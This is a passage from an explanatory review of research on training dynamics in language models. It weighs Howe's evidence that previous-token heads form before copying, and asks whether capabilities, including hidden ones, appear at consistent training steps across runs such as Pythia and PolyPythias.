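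The same problem affects the finding that all five Pythia runs learned to copy at the same step. Their checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are almost a factor of two apart, so any onset between them is recorded as the same step. Howe also trained 30 two-layer models on a made-up language, changing only the random seed. They learned to copy at between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. The latest onset was only 1.31 times the earliest, a difference that could easily fall between two published Pythia checkpoints.

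In these small models, the previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before copying. Howe calibrated on 15 runs, then used the head to forecast when copying would begin in the other 15. Every onset fell within its predicted interval, which was typically 300 steps wide. Training loss could be used to rank the runs just as well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

The paper's results warrant some caution. Howe is its only author, lists a personal e-mail address and no affiliation, and gives no sign that the paper was peer reviewed. He recorded his predictions in advance, but in his own public repository rather than an independent registry. He ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card, studied one capability in language models, and gives a partly wrong author list for Snell and colleagues' paper. However, he reports several failed predictions, including some that weaken his main result,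 and acknowledges that the spread between seeds only just passed his own test. His claim that the previous-token head forms first is more credible than his forecasts because it follows from how induction heads work.

His most useful experiment shows that a previous-token head is not a reliable sign of a hidden ability to copy. He designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one, and set up ten runs so that the models couldn't learn to copy. None of them did, but all ten formed the head because it helped with that prediction.

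A previous-token head only records which token came before each token. Without a later head that searches those records, the standard mechanism cannot copy a random sequence, however the prompt is worded. An intervention that directed attention to the right token would do this search for the model, whereas a hidden capability should need only a trigger. The previous-token head is therefore better evidence of partial learning than of a hidden capability. Similarly, probes found information about a subject's number in Pythia before the model could choose between "is" and "are".

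### A regular order, but rarely a regular date

Simple skills seem to form in a broadly regular order, at least when researchers count a skill as learned only once it is reliable. The evidence that skills form at the same point in every run is mainly for induction heads and other very early skills, in models with the same training recipe. Even in such models, individual prompts can start to work at widely varying points, and a small model may never learn a skill that another run of the same size acquires. Differences between tasks are also evidence against a single point at which hidden capabilities appear. For example, Mao and colleagues found different stages for arithmetic and programming in OLMo. The evidence for sudden onset is stronger for single prompts than for whole tasks, because different prompts start to work at different times.

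None of this directly tests the prediction that a capability's hidden onset varies less between runs than its visible one. In Howe's small models, the previous-token head formed before copying appeared, but its timing varied between runs by about as many steps. That head is only one part of the capability, however. A direct test would apply the same elicitation procedure and the same ordinary prompt to all ten PolyPythias runs at one size and compare the spread of the two onsets. Those models are small enough that this would take little compute, though the test would cover only simple skills.
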